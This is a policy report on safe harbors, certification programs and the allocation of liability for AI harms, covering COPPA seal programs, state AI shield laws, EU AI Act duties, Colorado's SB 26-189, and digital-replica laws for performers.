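According to its press release, *The Court of Justice declares that the Commission's US Safe Harbour Decision is invalid* (2015), the Court did not need to decide whether the scheme itself protected people well enough, so the false claims did not decide the case. The Court accepted self-certification in principle but held that its reliability depends on "effective detection and supervision mechanisms" that identify and punish violations in practice. It also held that the Commission's approval of a scheme cannot stop a national regulator from investigating an individual complaint. The same approach would suit an approved AI framework, since a regulator could presume that a company following it complies with the law and still investigate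 a complaint from someone the software had harmed.

### Children's privacy programs

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires websites and apps for children under 13 to notify parents and get their consent before collecting a child's data. Unlike the US-EU scheme, COPPA's safe harbor has an outside body that reviews each member.

Under the COPPA rule, an industry group can write its own guidelines and apply to the FTC for approval. eCFR's *Safe harbor programs*, the current text of the rule, requires the guidelines to protect children about as well as the FTC's own rules or better. The program must review every member at least once a year and discipline those that break the guidelines. The FTC treats a member that follows the guidelines as complying with most of the COPPA rule.

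Joining the program is not enough, because a member that breaks the guidelines loses the safe harbor's protection. But the FTC also considers a company's history in the program when it decides whether to investigate, which can help a member whose compliance nobody has tested properly. Members also pay for the program that reviews them.

TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, ran one of these programs and also certified companies under the US-EU Safe Harbor. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual review of companies more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The allegation covered all its seals, so it's unclear how many involved children's sites. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, less than $200 per alleged missed review, and agreed to report more about its COPPA work. New York's attorney general later found problems with the reviews it did carry out.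 According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, TRUSTe's yearly scans for tracking technology often omitted children's pages, and it accepted customers' assurances that their tracking was lawful.

In 2021 Aristotle became the first of the FTC's seven approved COPPA safe harbor programs to leave the list. The FTC had warned Aristotle that it might not be monitoring its members properly. When Aristotle's response proved inadequate, FTC staff said they would recommend revoking its approval, and it withdrew on June 1 before the Commission could vote. MediaPost's *Aristotle Removed From COPPA 'Safe Harbor' Program* quotes Aristotle's denial that it had intentionally ignored the COPPA standards. Samuel Levine, then the acting head of consumer protection at the FTC, saw "a clear conflict of interest" when the companies under review fund the reviewer.

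Parents also had trouble finding out which companies belonged to a program. The games company Miniclip claimed until mid-2019 to belong to a program that had terminated its membership in 2015, as the consumer group Public Knowledge (2024) pointed out to the FTC.

The best evidence on whether these programs changed anything comes from *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (2018), which reports an automated test of the data sent by 5,855 children's Android apps. The paper also examined 237 apps certified under COPPA programs and concluded that their privacy behavior was "not appreciably better". About 10 percent of the certified apps sent location or contact details without consent, double the rate in the larger group. A third sent identifiers to advertising or analytics companies whose terms ban their use in children's apps.

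The paper calls these potential violations because COPPA has exemptions that an automated test can't assess. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Safe Harbors Work for Children's Online Privacy Protection*, a rebuttal, notes that one of the researchers, Serge Egelman, founded a company that sells app scans. His commercial interest is a fair reason to want a second study, although the certification programs have one too.

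### Why bad companies want seals

The app study can't show whether certification did nothing or whether the developers whose apps collected the most data were the most eager to get certified. Economists call the second possibility adverse selection, and there is evidence of it in the market for website seals.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, starts from a simple condition. A seal should raise a consumer's trust only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones do:

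P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* examined more than 500,000 popular websites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that checked sites for spam, spyware and scams. It found that 5.4 percent of sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the rest.

A famous, honest site gains little from a seal, while a dubious site may gain many customers. A certifier that depends on fees has little reason to turn the dubious site away. Edelman reports that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. BBBOnLine, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, had some positive value.

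Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor measured spam and spyware, but TRUSTe mainly certified privacy practices. In response to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12 percent of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something before certification. Both accounts could be true, since a certifier can improve each site a little and still attract worse sites than average. Consumers would then be wrong to read the seal as a sign of a better site.

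### What the FTC changed in 2025

The FTC amended the COPPA rule in April 2025. Programs must now publish a list of their members and certified services and update it every six months. Such a list would have exposed Miniclip's claim. Their annual reports to the FTC must name every member, including those that left, and attach the complaints they received about violations. Starting in 2028, programs must describe the technology they use to assess members every three years.

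The yearly review must now cover data security as well as privacy. FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) records an objection from kidSAFE, an approved program, that reviewing security was beyond the programs' competence and would force them to raise fees. CARU, another program, replied that it had been reviewing security for over 20 years. *Foghorn Whistle Blows*, from BBB National Programs, which runs CARU, predicts that the changes will help more parents see the value of safe harbors.

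The FTC refused to make programs publish their assessments of individual members. It reasoned that the assessments may contain confidential information and that publication could discourage programs from identifying problems. Parents can therefore find out which apps have passed but not what the reviewer found. The new rule requires programs to describe their business model to the FTC, but it does not remove the conflict of interest created by members paying the programs that assess them.

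### Ohio's cybersecurity defense

In 2018 Ohio applied the idea to data breaches. Its law gives a company an affirmative defense to tort claims, such as negligence, if the company has a written security program that conforms to a recognized framework, including the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vorys, *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*, 2018). The law does not prevent lawsuits (Patterson Belknap, *Another State Data Security Law*).

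Nobody approves the program in advance, so the first real check comes when the company raises the defense in court. That check can be serious, because the victims' lawyers have a strong incentive to find gaps. But the victims pay for it, and they get nothing if the company passes. *New Ohio Law Leaves Residents Unprotected*, by the consumer group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, objects that the law lets companies avoid compensating people whose data they lost.

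There is little public evidence that the law changed what Ohio companies do. Companies keep their security programs private, and most breach lawsuits settle or are dismissed before a judge would examine the program. A convincing study would have to compare similar companies in Ohio and neighboring states before and after the law took effect that November. Several states have since passed similar laws without such a study. Connecticut's 2021 version protects companies less than Ohio's does, because it shields them from punitive damages but not from ordinary compensation.

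### What the AI shields cover

Lawmakers have used the same devices for AI, along with waivers that suspend a rule for a limited time:

| Law or bill | What the company avoids | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | A finding that it failed to take reasonable care against discrimination | The company, then the attorney general if there is a dispute | Repealed in May 2026, before it took effect |
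| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025) | Penalties for banned uses of AI | The company, then the attorney general | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| Utah's regulatory mitigation agreements (2024) | Some penalties under state rules named in the agreement | The state's AI policy office | Available since May 2024 |
| California's SB 813 (2025) | Some liability for injury or property damage | A private body that the state licenses | Did not pass in 2025 |
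| SANDBOX Act (2025) | Federal rules named in a waiver | The White House science office and federal agencies | Introduced in Congress in September 2025, not enacted |

Colorado's 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. A company that used AI for these decisions could show reasonable care by keeping a risk management program consistent with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). A company that met the law's requirements was presumed to have taken reasonable care, but the attorney general could rebut that presumption.

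The affirmative defense required more of a company, which had to discover the violation through feedback, testing or an internal review, fix it, and otherwise follow NIST's framework or an equivalent one. The replacement law doesn't include this defense. It gives companies 60 days to fix a violation after the attorney general notifies them, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Goodwin expects many companies to keep following frameworks anyway, because they may need evidence of reasonable care.

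NIST's framework is a weak test for a safe harbor because NIST did not write it as a test. It is a voluntary guide, published in 2023, for assigning responsibility for AI risks and then identifying, measuring and managing them. Each organization decides for itself how much risk to accept, and NIST does not certify anyone. A company could document its hiring tool's effect on women, decide that the effect was tolerable, and argue that it had followed the framework. Outside auditors can at least certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, but the audit mainly examines how the company manages AI, not whether a given system discriminates.

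The Texas law also shields a company from liability if it discovers a violation through feedback, through testing, by following state guidelines, or through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. But the law bans only intentional discrimination, and a company that discriminates on purpose already knows it. The defense is almost irrelevant to an ordinary hiring tool that is biased by accident, because the tool doesn't violate this law. State and federal employment law still applies.

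Utah's agreements are narrower and easier to supervise. A company applies to the state's AI office to try out a product, and the agreement limits how many people may use it and for how long, normally up to a year with one extension. In return, the state can promise lower fines and time to fix violations, and the agreement can specify when the company must compensate users. In January 2026, Utah announced that it would let software from Doctronic renew some prescriptions without a doctor's approval each time. Doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, which checks the software's actual decisions before the company gets the full benefit of the waiver.

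The SANDBOX Act, a bill by Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, would offer two-year waivers from federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total. A company would have to describe the risks and how it planned to reduce them. The White House science office could overrule an agency that refused a waiver. A ten-year waiver is hard to call an experiment, and an office whose job includes promoting AI is an odd choice to review a safety agency's refusal.

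SB 813 would have had the same structure as the COPPA programs. California's attorney general would have licensed private organizations to certify AI systems. In an early version of the bill, a developer with a certificate would have had an affirmative defense when sued over an injury. Supporters of the idea argue that the state needs to supervise only the certifiers.

### One hiring tool under three rules

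The legal effect of a safe harbor matters as much as the standard behind it. Suppose the parcel company uses software to screen applicants for driving jobs. The software marks people down for gaps in their work history, so it rejects many qualified women who took time off to care for children. In one year, 200 women miss out and lose $10,000 each, or $2 million in total. The law also provides a $1 million penalty. The company has a risk policy, a responsible manager and an annual review, all consistent with a recognized framework, but it never compared the pass rates of men and women.

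If following the framework is a complete defense, the company only has to document that it did so, and the women recover nothing even if the judge is sure the software discriminated.

If following the framework shifts the burden of proof, the court presumes that the company took reasonable care, and the women have to show that it did not. The missing comparison of pass rates is strong evidence for them. They can win the full $2 million if they can get the company's records and pay for an expert to analyze them.

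If following the framework only reduces the penalty, the women's case is as strong as it would be without the framework. They recover their $2 million, and the company avoids the $1 million penalty.

The three rules also give the company different reasons to test the software before using it. Suppose there is a 1 in 5 chance that the software has a fault like this, and that an outside test for $150,000 would find it in time to fix it. Writing the framework documents costs $50,000. Without a shield, the women and the state have an even chance of proving their case if the software is faulty. Suppose a presumption cuts that chance to 1 in 5:

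| Rule | Cost if the company tests | Expected cost if it doesn't test | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | $150,000 | $300,000 | Test |
| Framework ends the case | $150,000 | $50,000 | Write the documents |
| Framework shifts the burden | $150,000 | $170,000 | Test, but only just |
| Framework reduces the penalty | $150,000 | $250,000 | Test |

With these figures, the company would pay for the test without the complete shield but not with it. Under the burden-shifting rule, whether it tests depends on how easily the women can get evidence. If their chance of proving the case fell below 1 in 6, the documents would be cheaper than the test.

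Individuals could not sue under Colorado's 2024 law or the Texas law, so the safe harbors in those laws would have worked only against the attorney general. The women could still have sued for sex discrimination under federal law, where a state safe harbor is no defense.

### Do shields get companies to test?

The table assumes that claims are likely to succeed. The argument for shields is strongest when they aren't, because the company might then not test under any of these rules. Suppose that rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected, so the chance of a successful claim is 1 in 10. The company's expected liability is then only $60,000 a year. A $150,000 test would still pay for itself if the company planned to use the software for three more years. But if the company has already used the software for a year, the test could also produce a report proving that last year's applicants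 suffered discrimination. If that report raised the chance of a successful claim for last year to 9 in 10, it would add $480,000 to the company's expected liability, and the company would be better off not testing.

A defense for companies that find and fix their own violations removes the legal risk of testing, so testing becomes worthwhile. Last year's applicants lose their claims, but they had only a 1 in 10 chance of winning, and everyone who applies afterward gets a fairer tool. Colorado's affirmative defense came close to this design, but the legislature repealed it before any company could use it, so nobody knows how much testing it would have produced. The FTC keeps COPPA assessments confidential for a similar reason, since a reviewer who expects publication may prefer not to find problems.

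This argument supports a legal shield for companies that test and then fix what they find, but not for companies that only join a program or keep a policy on file, which is much closer to what the privacy schemes rewarded. Safe Harbor members got their legal benefit from the date of their letter. TRUSTe's customers kept their seals through years when TRUSTe missed some of its reviews. Companies responded to the incentive, but mostly by doing what others could see, such as publishing a privacy policy.

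A requirement for an outside test helps only if the tester is willing to report a bad result. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, measured how much this depends on who pays. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that 7 percent of the factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59 percent. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team check some readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution.

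California's licensed certifiers would have been in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors before the reform if AI developers had chosen and paid them. A state could copy the reform by collecting a fee from every developer that wants the shield, assigning each one a certifier, and retesting a sample of the systems that pass. Developers would probably object to sharing an unreleased model with a certifier they had not chosen, and few organizations can test the most advanced systems. Software used for hiring is easier to test, because a certifier can run the same 1,000 sample applications through every product and compare the pass rates.

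## Who answers for harm when companies divide their duties by contract?

Companies usually decide by contract which of them has to test hiring software and which pays if the software discriminates anyway. Rejected applicants never see that contract, and how much it affects them depends on the law. The EU's AI Act lets companies move some duties between them, while a new Colorado law voids certain clauses that shift liability for discrimination.

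A hiring product typically involves three companies. A model developer trains a general-purpose language model. A second company builds a product on it, such as software that scores résumés. The EU calls this company the provider, and Colorado calls it a developer. The deployer, here the parcel company, uses the product.

Each company has a reason to want someone else to carry the legal duties. The model developer may earn a few cents per résumé and cannot see what its customers' products do. The vendor of the scoring software knows how it works, but the customer chooses the cutoff score and sees who gets rejected. The parcel company bought the software because it could not build its own, and it cannot see how it works.

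### What vendors accept in their contracts

Vendors write most of these contracts and limit their own liability in them. TermScout, a contract analysis company, found that 88 percent of AI vendors capped their own liability, while only 38 percent capped the customer's. Only 17 percent gave a warranty on regulatory compliance. These figures, which Stanford's CodeX center published in 2025, probably describe standard terms better than the deals that large customers negotiate. A 2024 study by Lilian Edwards and colleagues similarly found that generative AI companies' terms present the providers as neutral platforms and leave users responsible for the output.

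Suppose the parcel company pays the vendor $12,000 a year, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, a common formula. If the software wrongly rejects the 200 women in the earlier example, the parcel company owes them $2 million and can recover only $12,000 from the vendor.

Vendors accept more liability when customers have a strong reason to ask. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have promised to defend business customers whom copyright owners sue over AI output. Customers worry about these lawsuits because copyright owners can afford to bring them. Promises to cover discrimination claims are much rarer, and rejected applicants rarely learn that software was involved. This fits the prediction that companies will give little attention to outsiders who are unlikely to recover money.

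### When the buyer becomes the provider

Hiring software is high-risk under the EU's AI Act, and its provider has most of the duties. The provider must manage the risks, document the system and its training data, and assess whether the system complies with the Act before selling it. The deployer has lighter duties, such as human oversight. The EU has postponed these duties, so they do not apply yet.

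Under Article 25, a company other than the original provider takes over the provider's duties if it does any of these things:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

Under Article 25, a contract can change who holds the provider's duties only in cases of rebranding. The rebranding rule applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the duties differently, but the rules on modifying a system or changing its purpose have no such phrase. So if the parcel company puts its logo on a vendor's hiring software, their contract can leave the provider's duties with the vendor.

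It is unclear whether the contract also binds the regulator. On a broad reading, the vendor remains the provider and the authorities must pursue the vendor. On a narrower reading, the companies may decide who does the paperwork, but the authorities can still hold the parcel company responsible. The broad reading would do applicants limited harm, because the vendor would still owe every duty of a provider and the parcel company would keep its own duties as deployer. Applicants would be worse off mainly if the vendor were abroad or insolvent.

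When another company becomes the provider, the original provider must cooperate with it, including by handing over information and giving reasonable technical access. This duty does not apply if the original provider "has clearly specified" that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one, which it can do in a single sentence of its terms.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Companies that publish free, open-source components are exempt, unless those components are general-purpose models. The Act does not regulate how these agreements divide the cost of a lawsuit. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed making unfair terms unenforceable when a company imposed them on a small business or start-up that needed its components, but the final Act omits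 this rule.

### Excluding the EU by license

A model developer can go further and exclude its model from the whole EU market. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that builds a general-purpose model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the model's provider if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the model's distribution and use there, including inside other companies' products.

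Tencent's license for Hunyuan-A13B, a language model released in June 2025, does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and it forbids using the model or its output there. If a Dutch start-up ignored this and sold résumé software built on the model, it would breach the license and take on the model provider's duties under the AI Act. Those duties include documenting how Tencent trained the model, and the start-up does not have that documentation.

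Meta's license for Llama 4 withholds rights from companies based in the EU but lets people there use products that contain the model. An American company can therefore sell Europeans a product built on Llama 4, so Meta has probably not excluded the EU market in the Commission's sense.

The Commission's approach is fair to a developer that stays out of Europe, and the cost of giving up European customers discourages abuse. But if the model ends up in a European product anyway, the regulator can act only against a company that knows little about the model. A developer that knowingly kept serving European customers would have a weak claim to have excluded them. The guidelines are the Commission's own interpretation, which the Court of Justice could reject.

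### Colorado's limit on indemnities

Colorado's SB 26-189, signed on May 14, 2026, applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. It replaced the 2024 act, whose affirmative defense no company ever used. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. But it adds rules on how companies share liability, which the old act lacked (Holland & Knight, 2026).

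As signed, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a court that finds a violation of the state's discrimination law to divide fault between developers and deployers according to their relative responsibility. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for.

The companies cannot undo this division by contract. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability, and SB 26-189 voids any clause that explicitly or in effect indemnifies a company against damages for its own part in the discrimination. Companies may still buy insurance.

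The ban can change who tests the software. Suppose ten employers use the same product, which has a 1 in 5 chance of having a defect that would cost the women at each employer $1 million in total. As before, the women have an even chance of proving their case, and a test costs $150,000. Each employer expects to pay at most $100,000, so no employer tests. If the vendor is liable for a quarter of the damages, it expects to pay $25,000 per employer, or $250,000 in total, so it runs one test for everyone. If the employers had to indemnify the vendor, the vendor would expect to pay nothing, and nobody would test.

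American courts have used similar reasoning. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), disability groups had sued an apartment company over buildings that people in wheelchairs could not use properly. The company settled and tried to recover the cost from its architect. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because an owner that could pass on the whole cost would have less reason to follow federal disability and housing law.

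Dividing fault can also hurt the victim. SB 26-189 does not create joint and several liability, though it leaves in place any that already exists. If an applicant wins $10,000 and the court assigns a quarter of the fault to a vendor that has gone bankrupt, the applicant may be unable to collect $2,500 of it. With joint and several liability, that loss would fall on the employer that chose the vendor.

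### A tool that was "not for hiring"

Suppose a vendor sells résumé-scoring software to colleges and career coaches, who use it to help people improve their résumés. The vendor's terms forbid using the scores to choose between job applicants. The parcel company buys a subscription anyway and automatically rejects every would-be driver who scores below 60. The software marks down gaps in employment, so the company rejects a woman who spent two years at home with a child.

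OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use barred people from using output about a person to make employment decisions or other decisions that could have a "legal or material impact" on that person.

In the EU, the parcel company has most likely become the provider of a high-risk system by changing the intended purpose of an ordinary one. It now has to document how the software was built, but the vendor does not have to help, because the vendor's terms excluded this use. The parcel company probably cannot comply, so it would have to stop using the tool for hiring. If it continued, it would risk a fine with the same maximum as the fine for developers of general-purpose models.

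As deployer, the parcel company must also tell the applicant that it uses a high-risk system and, if she asks, explain what part the software played in the decision. The GDPR separately restricts fully automated rejections. The applicant can complain to the authorities under the AI Act, but the Act gives her no right to compensation. To seek compensation, she has to sue the employer under national discrimination law. If she can show facts that suggest sex discrimination, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate.

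Someone who loses a job because of an AI system has little chance against its vendor. The European Commission abandoned its proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. The EU's new product liability rules cover software, and companies cannot contract out of their liability to victims. But the rules provide compensation only for injury and damage to property or data, not for a lost job.

In Colorado, the software falls under SB 26-189 because of how the parcel company uses it, whatever the vendor intended. The parcel company must give notice that it uses the software, which can be a prominent link on its application page. Within 30 days of rejecting the applicant, it must explain in plain language what part the software played. She can ask the company to correct wrong data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", to have a person reconsider the decision. These rights are new to employees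 and job applicants because the state's general privacy law expressly excludes them (Ogletree Deakins, 2026).

The vendor owes no documentation for a use it did not sell, which weakens the applicant's rights against the parcel company. The company must disclose only what the vendor told it about details such as the types of data the software used. The human reviewer must have enough information to understand the score's intended use, its limitations and the main factors behind it. A reviewer who learned the intended use would find that the vendor had ruled out hiring. The parcel company might argue that such a review is not commercially reasonable without the vendor's help. The attorney general could reply that the company created the problem by breaking the vendor's terms.

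If the applicant proves discrimination, the parcel company is liable. SB 26-189 shields the vendor and exempts it from the ban on indemnities if it met its documentation duties. A vendor that never sold the tool for such decisions has almost no such duties, so it probably qualifies. It can then make the parcel company pay its legal costs if the applicant sues them both.

| | EU | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
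| The parcel company owes the applicant | Notice and, on request, an explanation | Notice, an explanation within 30 days, data correction, and human review if commercially reasonable |
| The vendor owes the applicant | Nothing under the AI Act | Nothing under SB 26-189 |
| The vendor owes the parcel company | No documentation | No documentation |
| Who enforces these duties | The authorities | The attorney general |
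| Who compensates the applicant | The employer, under discrimination law | The employer, under discrimination law |

The result changes if the vendor's behavior contradicts its terms. Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose depends on sales material as well as instructions. In Colorado, marketing or configuring the tool for hiring can make the vendor liable. A vendor that advertised "find better candidates faster", or whose staff helped the parcel company set the cutoff at 60, could not rely on the ban in its terms.

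A vendor that merely notices the misuse is in a better position. When a developer learns of a use, SB 26-189 imposes documentation duties on it only if the use is consistent with what the developer intended and contracted for. If the vendor sees thousands of driver applications in a career-coaching product, SB 26-189 does not require it to act while it continues to collect fees.

The ban could have a greater effect if the parcel company used a general chatbot to score the résumés. SB 26-189 does not cover a chatbot that nobody intended or marketed for such decisions, if its acceptable use policy prohibits using its content for them. The parcel company could then argue that it owes the applicant neither notice nor review, because of a policy written by a company she has never dealt with. But the exemption probably does not apply, because it requires that the chatbot not be "configured, or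 intended by a person" for these decisions, and an employer that sets one up to score applicants has configured it for them.

Applicants may also have federal claims against vendors. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40, alleges that Workday's screening software repeatedly rejected him and that he lost out on more than 100 jobs. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let his case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Workday sells its software for hiring, and the theory would be harder to use against a vendor that forbids that use.

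### Colorado's rules and the xAI lawsuit

The notice and review duties start on January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date on November 20, but details were unsettled. Byte Back (2026) reports that the attorney general's draft rules would extend duties to "midstream developers", and Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* describes two competing tests for which tools the law covers. In October the US Chamber of Commerce asked for a delay of at least a year after the final rules. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) objected that the attorney general had offered only a statement that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

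For now, the attorney general cannot enforce the law. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the 2024 act, arguing among other things that it violated free speech and equal protection, and the federal government joined the case on xAI's side. The state agreed to a pause. Magistrate Judge Chung's *Minute Order* (2026), issued on April 27, also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session, including SB 26-189. It bars the attorney general from starting an investigation or any other enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction.

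xAI has 28 days from the adoption of final rules to make that request. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) listed no such request in mid-November. If the rules became final on December 31, xAI could wait until January 28, and a ruling might take months more. The order is not limited to xAI. Read literally, it also means that the attorney general can never pursue any company for violations during this period.

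If the parcel company rejected the applicant in January without any notice, she could not sue over the missing notice, because only the attorney general can enforce that duty. The attorney general could not seek the penalty of up to $20,000 per violation while the order is in force. Her discrimination claim would be unaffected, since the order restrains only the attorney general. The rules on sharing fault and voiding indemnities will also take effect on January 1 despite the order, because they apply in private lawsuits. But she would first have to find out that software had scored her résumé, which she should have learned from the notice.

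## Have union agreements in film and news strengthened AI protections in law?

Union agreements in film have strengthened AI protections in law. Hollywood actors won a consent rule through a 2023 strike, and within a year California passed a law with much the same rule that also protects performers outside the union. News unions have relied mainly on their contracts, one of which led a publisher to shut down two AI tools.

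### The 2023 contracts

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents film and television writers, and SAG-AFTRA represents actors and other performers. Both unions bargain with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which represents the studios, and both went on strike in 2023, the writers for 148 days and the actors for 118.

The writers' contract stops a studio from treating AI text as source material, so the studio cannot have software draft a script and then pay a writer the lower rate for a rewrite. The studio must also tell writers when material it gives them is AI-generated, and it cannot require them to use AI.

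The actors worried most about digital replicas, which are AI copies of a performer's voice or likeness. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2602 (Kalra)* (2024) quotes a press account of the union's fear that studios would get consent to replicas at "initial employment", when an actor is least able to refuse, and then reuse the scans without further pay. The studios disputed the union's account of the studios' proposal. Under the final contract, a studio needs the actor's consent to a reasonably specific description of how it will use the replica. If the actor helped make the replica, the studio pays for the days the actor would have worked in person. If the studio builds it from existing footage, the actor negotiates a fee, with no minimum.

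Littler's *New York's Digital Replica Law* notes that the contract also lets the union meet each studio twice a year to discuss the studio's plans for AI. According to SAG-AFTRA (2023), 78.33 percent of voters approved the contract, on a turnout of 38.15 percent.

### California's AB 2602

The Office of Assemblymember Ash Kalra (2024) announced AB 2602 in February 2024 with SAG-AFTRA and the state's labor federation. The bill's wording closely follows the strike settlement, but the idea did not come only from there, since Kalra had introduced an earlier version in 2023. *California Artificial Intelligence (AI) Performer Bills Summary* (2024), by the Joint Policy Committee, which bargains with SAG-AFTRA for advertisers, notes that the requirement of a "reasonably specific" description mirrors the actors' contract. It also reports that the Motion Picture Association dropped its opposition after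 legislators protected common post-production work, such as remastering.

Under California Legislature's *AB 2602* (2024), a replica clause is unenforceable only if all three of these conditions are true:

1. The clause lets a company create and use a replica in place of work the person would otherwise have done in person.
2. The clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
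3. The person had neither a lawyer nor a union representing them in the way the law requires.

The first condition covers any contract for personal or professional services, so it would apply to a university that wanted to replace a lecturer with a replica. But it may not cover a replica that does something the person could not have done. A studio that uses a replica to show a 70-year-old actor at 25 could argue that it has not replaced any work the actor would have performed.

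The second condition has an exception. A clause that doesn't describe the uses is still enforceable if they fit the rest of the contract and the "fundamental character" of what the performer recorded. Correcting a mispronounced word probably fits, but generating a new scene probably doesn't. CDAS's *California Passes AI Digital Replica Law for Performers*, from an entertainment law firm, calls this guidance vague.

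Under the third condition, a lawyer counts only if they negotiated the replica rights and the performer signed or initialed a document that states the commercial terms clearly and conspicuously. An agent who isn't a lawyer does not count. A union counts if it represents workers who do the proposed work and its collective agreement "expressly addresses" uses of digital replicas.

Suppose a game studio hires a voice actor for a week of recording, and the contract lets the studio use the actor's voice in any way, forever. If the actor has no lawyer or union, the studio can't enforce that clause to generate new dialogue. It can if a lawyer negotiated the clause and the terms are clear, or if a union contract covers the job and addresses replicas, although the union contract may impose stricter rules.

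If the clause instead allows the studio to generate further dialogue for the same character in two named sequels, it binds the actor even with no lawyer, no union and no extra pay. Kalra's office described the bill as requiring both informed consent and representation, but a company can satisfy the law with either a specific description of the use or proper representation, and the law sets no minimum fee.

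AB 2602 applies to new replica performances recorded from January 1, 2025, whatever the date of the contract. That helps actors who permanently signed away their voices years ago. But it leaves exclusivity clauses in force. If a voice actor also promised not to license a replica to anyone else, the studio might lose the right to use a replica while its competitors still could not license one. The law also sets no penalty, so an actor whose replica is used anyway has to sue under another law.

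### New York's law and the NO FAKES bill

New York's law, *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (New York State Senate, 2025), took effect at the same time and has nearly the same three conditions. It differs mainly in its drafting. Its condition on lawyers applies where no lawyer negotiated the rights "and the licensing terms are not stated clearly". Read literally, this would let a company enforce a vague clause against a performer who had no lawyer, as long as a separately signed document stated the terms clearly. That would defeat much of the law's purpose, so a court might well interpret the condition the same way as California's. New York also covers only replicas that a layperson could not readily tell from the real person, while California covers highly realistic ones that are readily identifiable as that person.

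The federal NO FAKES bill would go further by giving everyone a property right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it unanimously on June 18, 2026, but it still needed to pass both houses (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). As introduced, the *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would limit a living person's license to ten years. A minor's license would last at most five years, end at 18 and need a court's approval.

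None of those limits applies if a collective agreement that "addresses digital replicas" governs the license:

| | California and New York | NO FAKES bill |
|---|---|---|
| Specific description of uses | Enough to save the clause | Required in every license |
| Performer's lawyer negotiated the rights | Can save a vague clause | Does not lift any requirement |
| Union contract addresses replicas | Saves a vague clause | Lifts all the license requirements |
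| Maximum length | None | 10 years, or 5 for a minor |
| Court approval for a minor | Not required by these laws | Required |

The bill therefore gives a union more power to lower protection than the state laws do. A child actor's union contract could allow a 20-year license without a judge's approval and without offering anything comparable in return. SAG-AFTRA has little reason to sign such a contract, but the bill applies to any union, and its "addresses" test is even looser than SB 947's "protection from algorithmic management". The bill could easily bar agreements from removing court approval for minors.

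The ten-year limit mainly stops the company from generating new performances, because a film that already contains an authorized replica may stay in circulation after the license ends.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's office says in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* that the NO FAKES Act would preempt future state laws on digital replicas. The two existing laws might survive, but a state that later wanted to guarantee pay for replicas might not be able to.

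### Why the law looks for a lawyer or a union

A court cannot easily tell whether an actor freely agreed to a digital replica clause, but it can check whether a lawyer negotiated the clause or a union contract covers it. AB 2602 treats either fact as evidence that the consent was genuine. For a performer with neither, the law instead requires the clause to describe specifically how the replica will be used.

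The bill therefore benefits people outside the union most. When the governor signed it, the Office of Assemblymember Ash Kalra (2024) singled out non-union performers and video game voice actors, whom the 2023 contract did not cover, as especially vulnerable to clauses that permanently grant rights to their voice and likeness.

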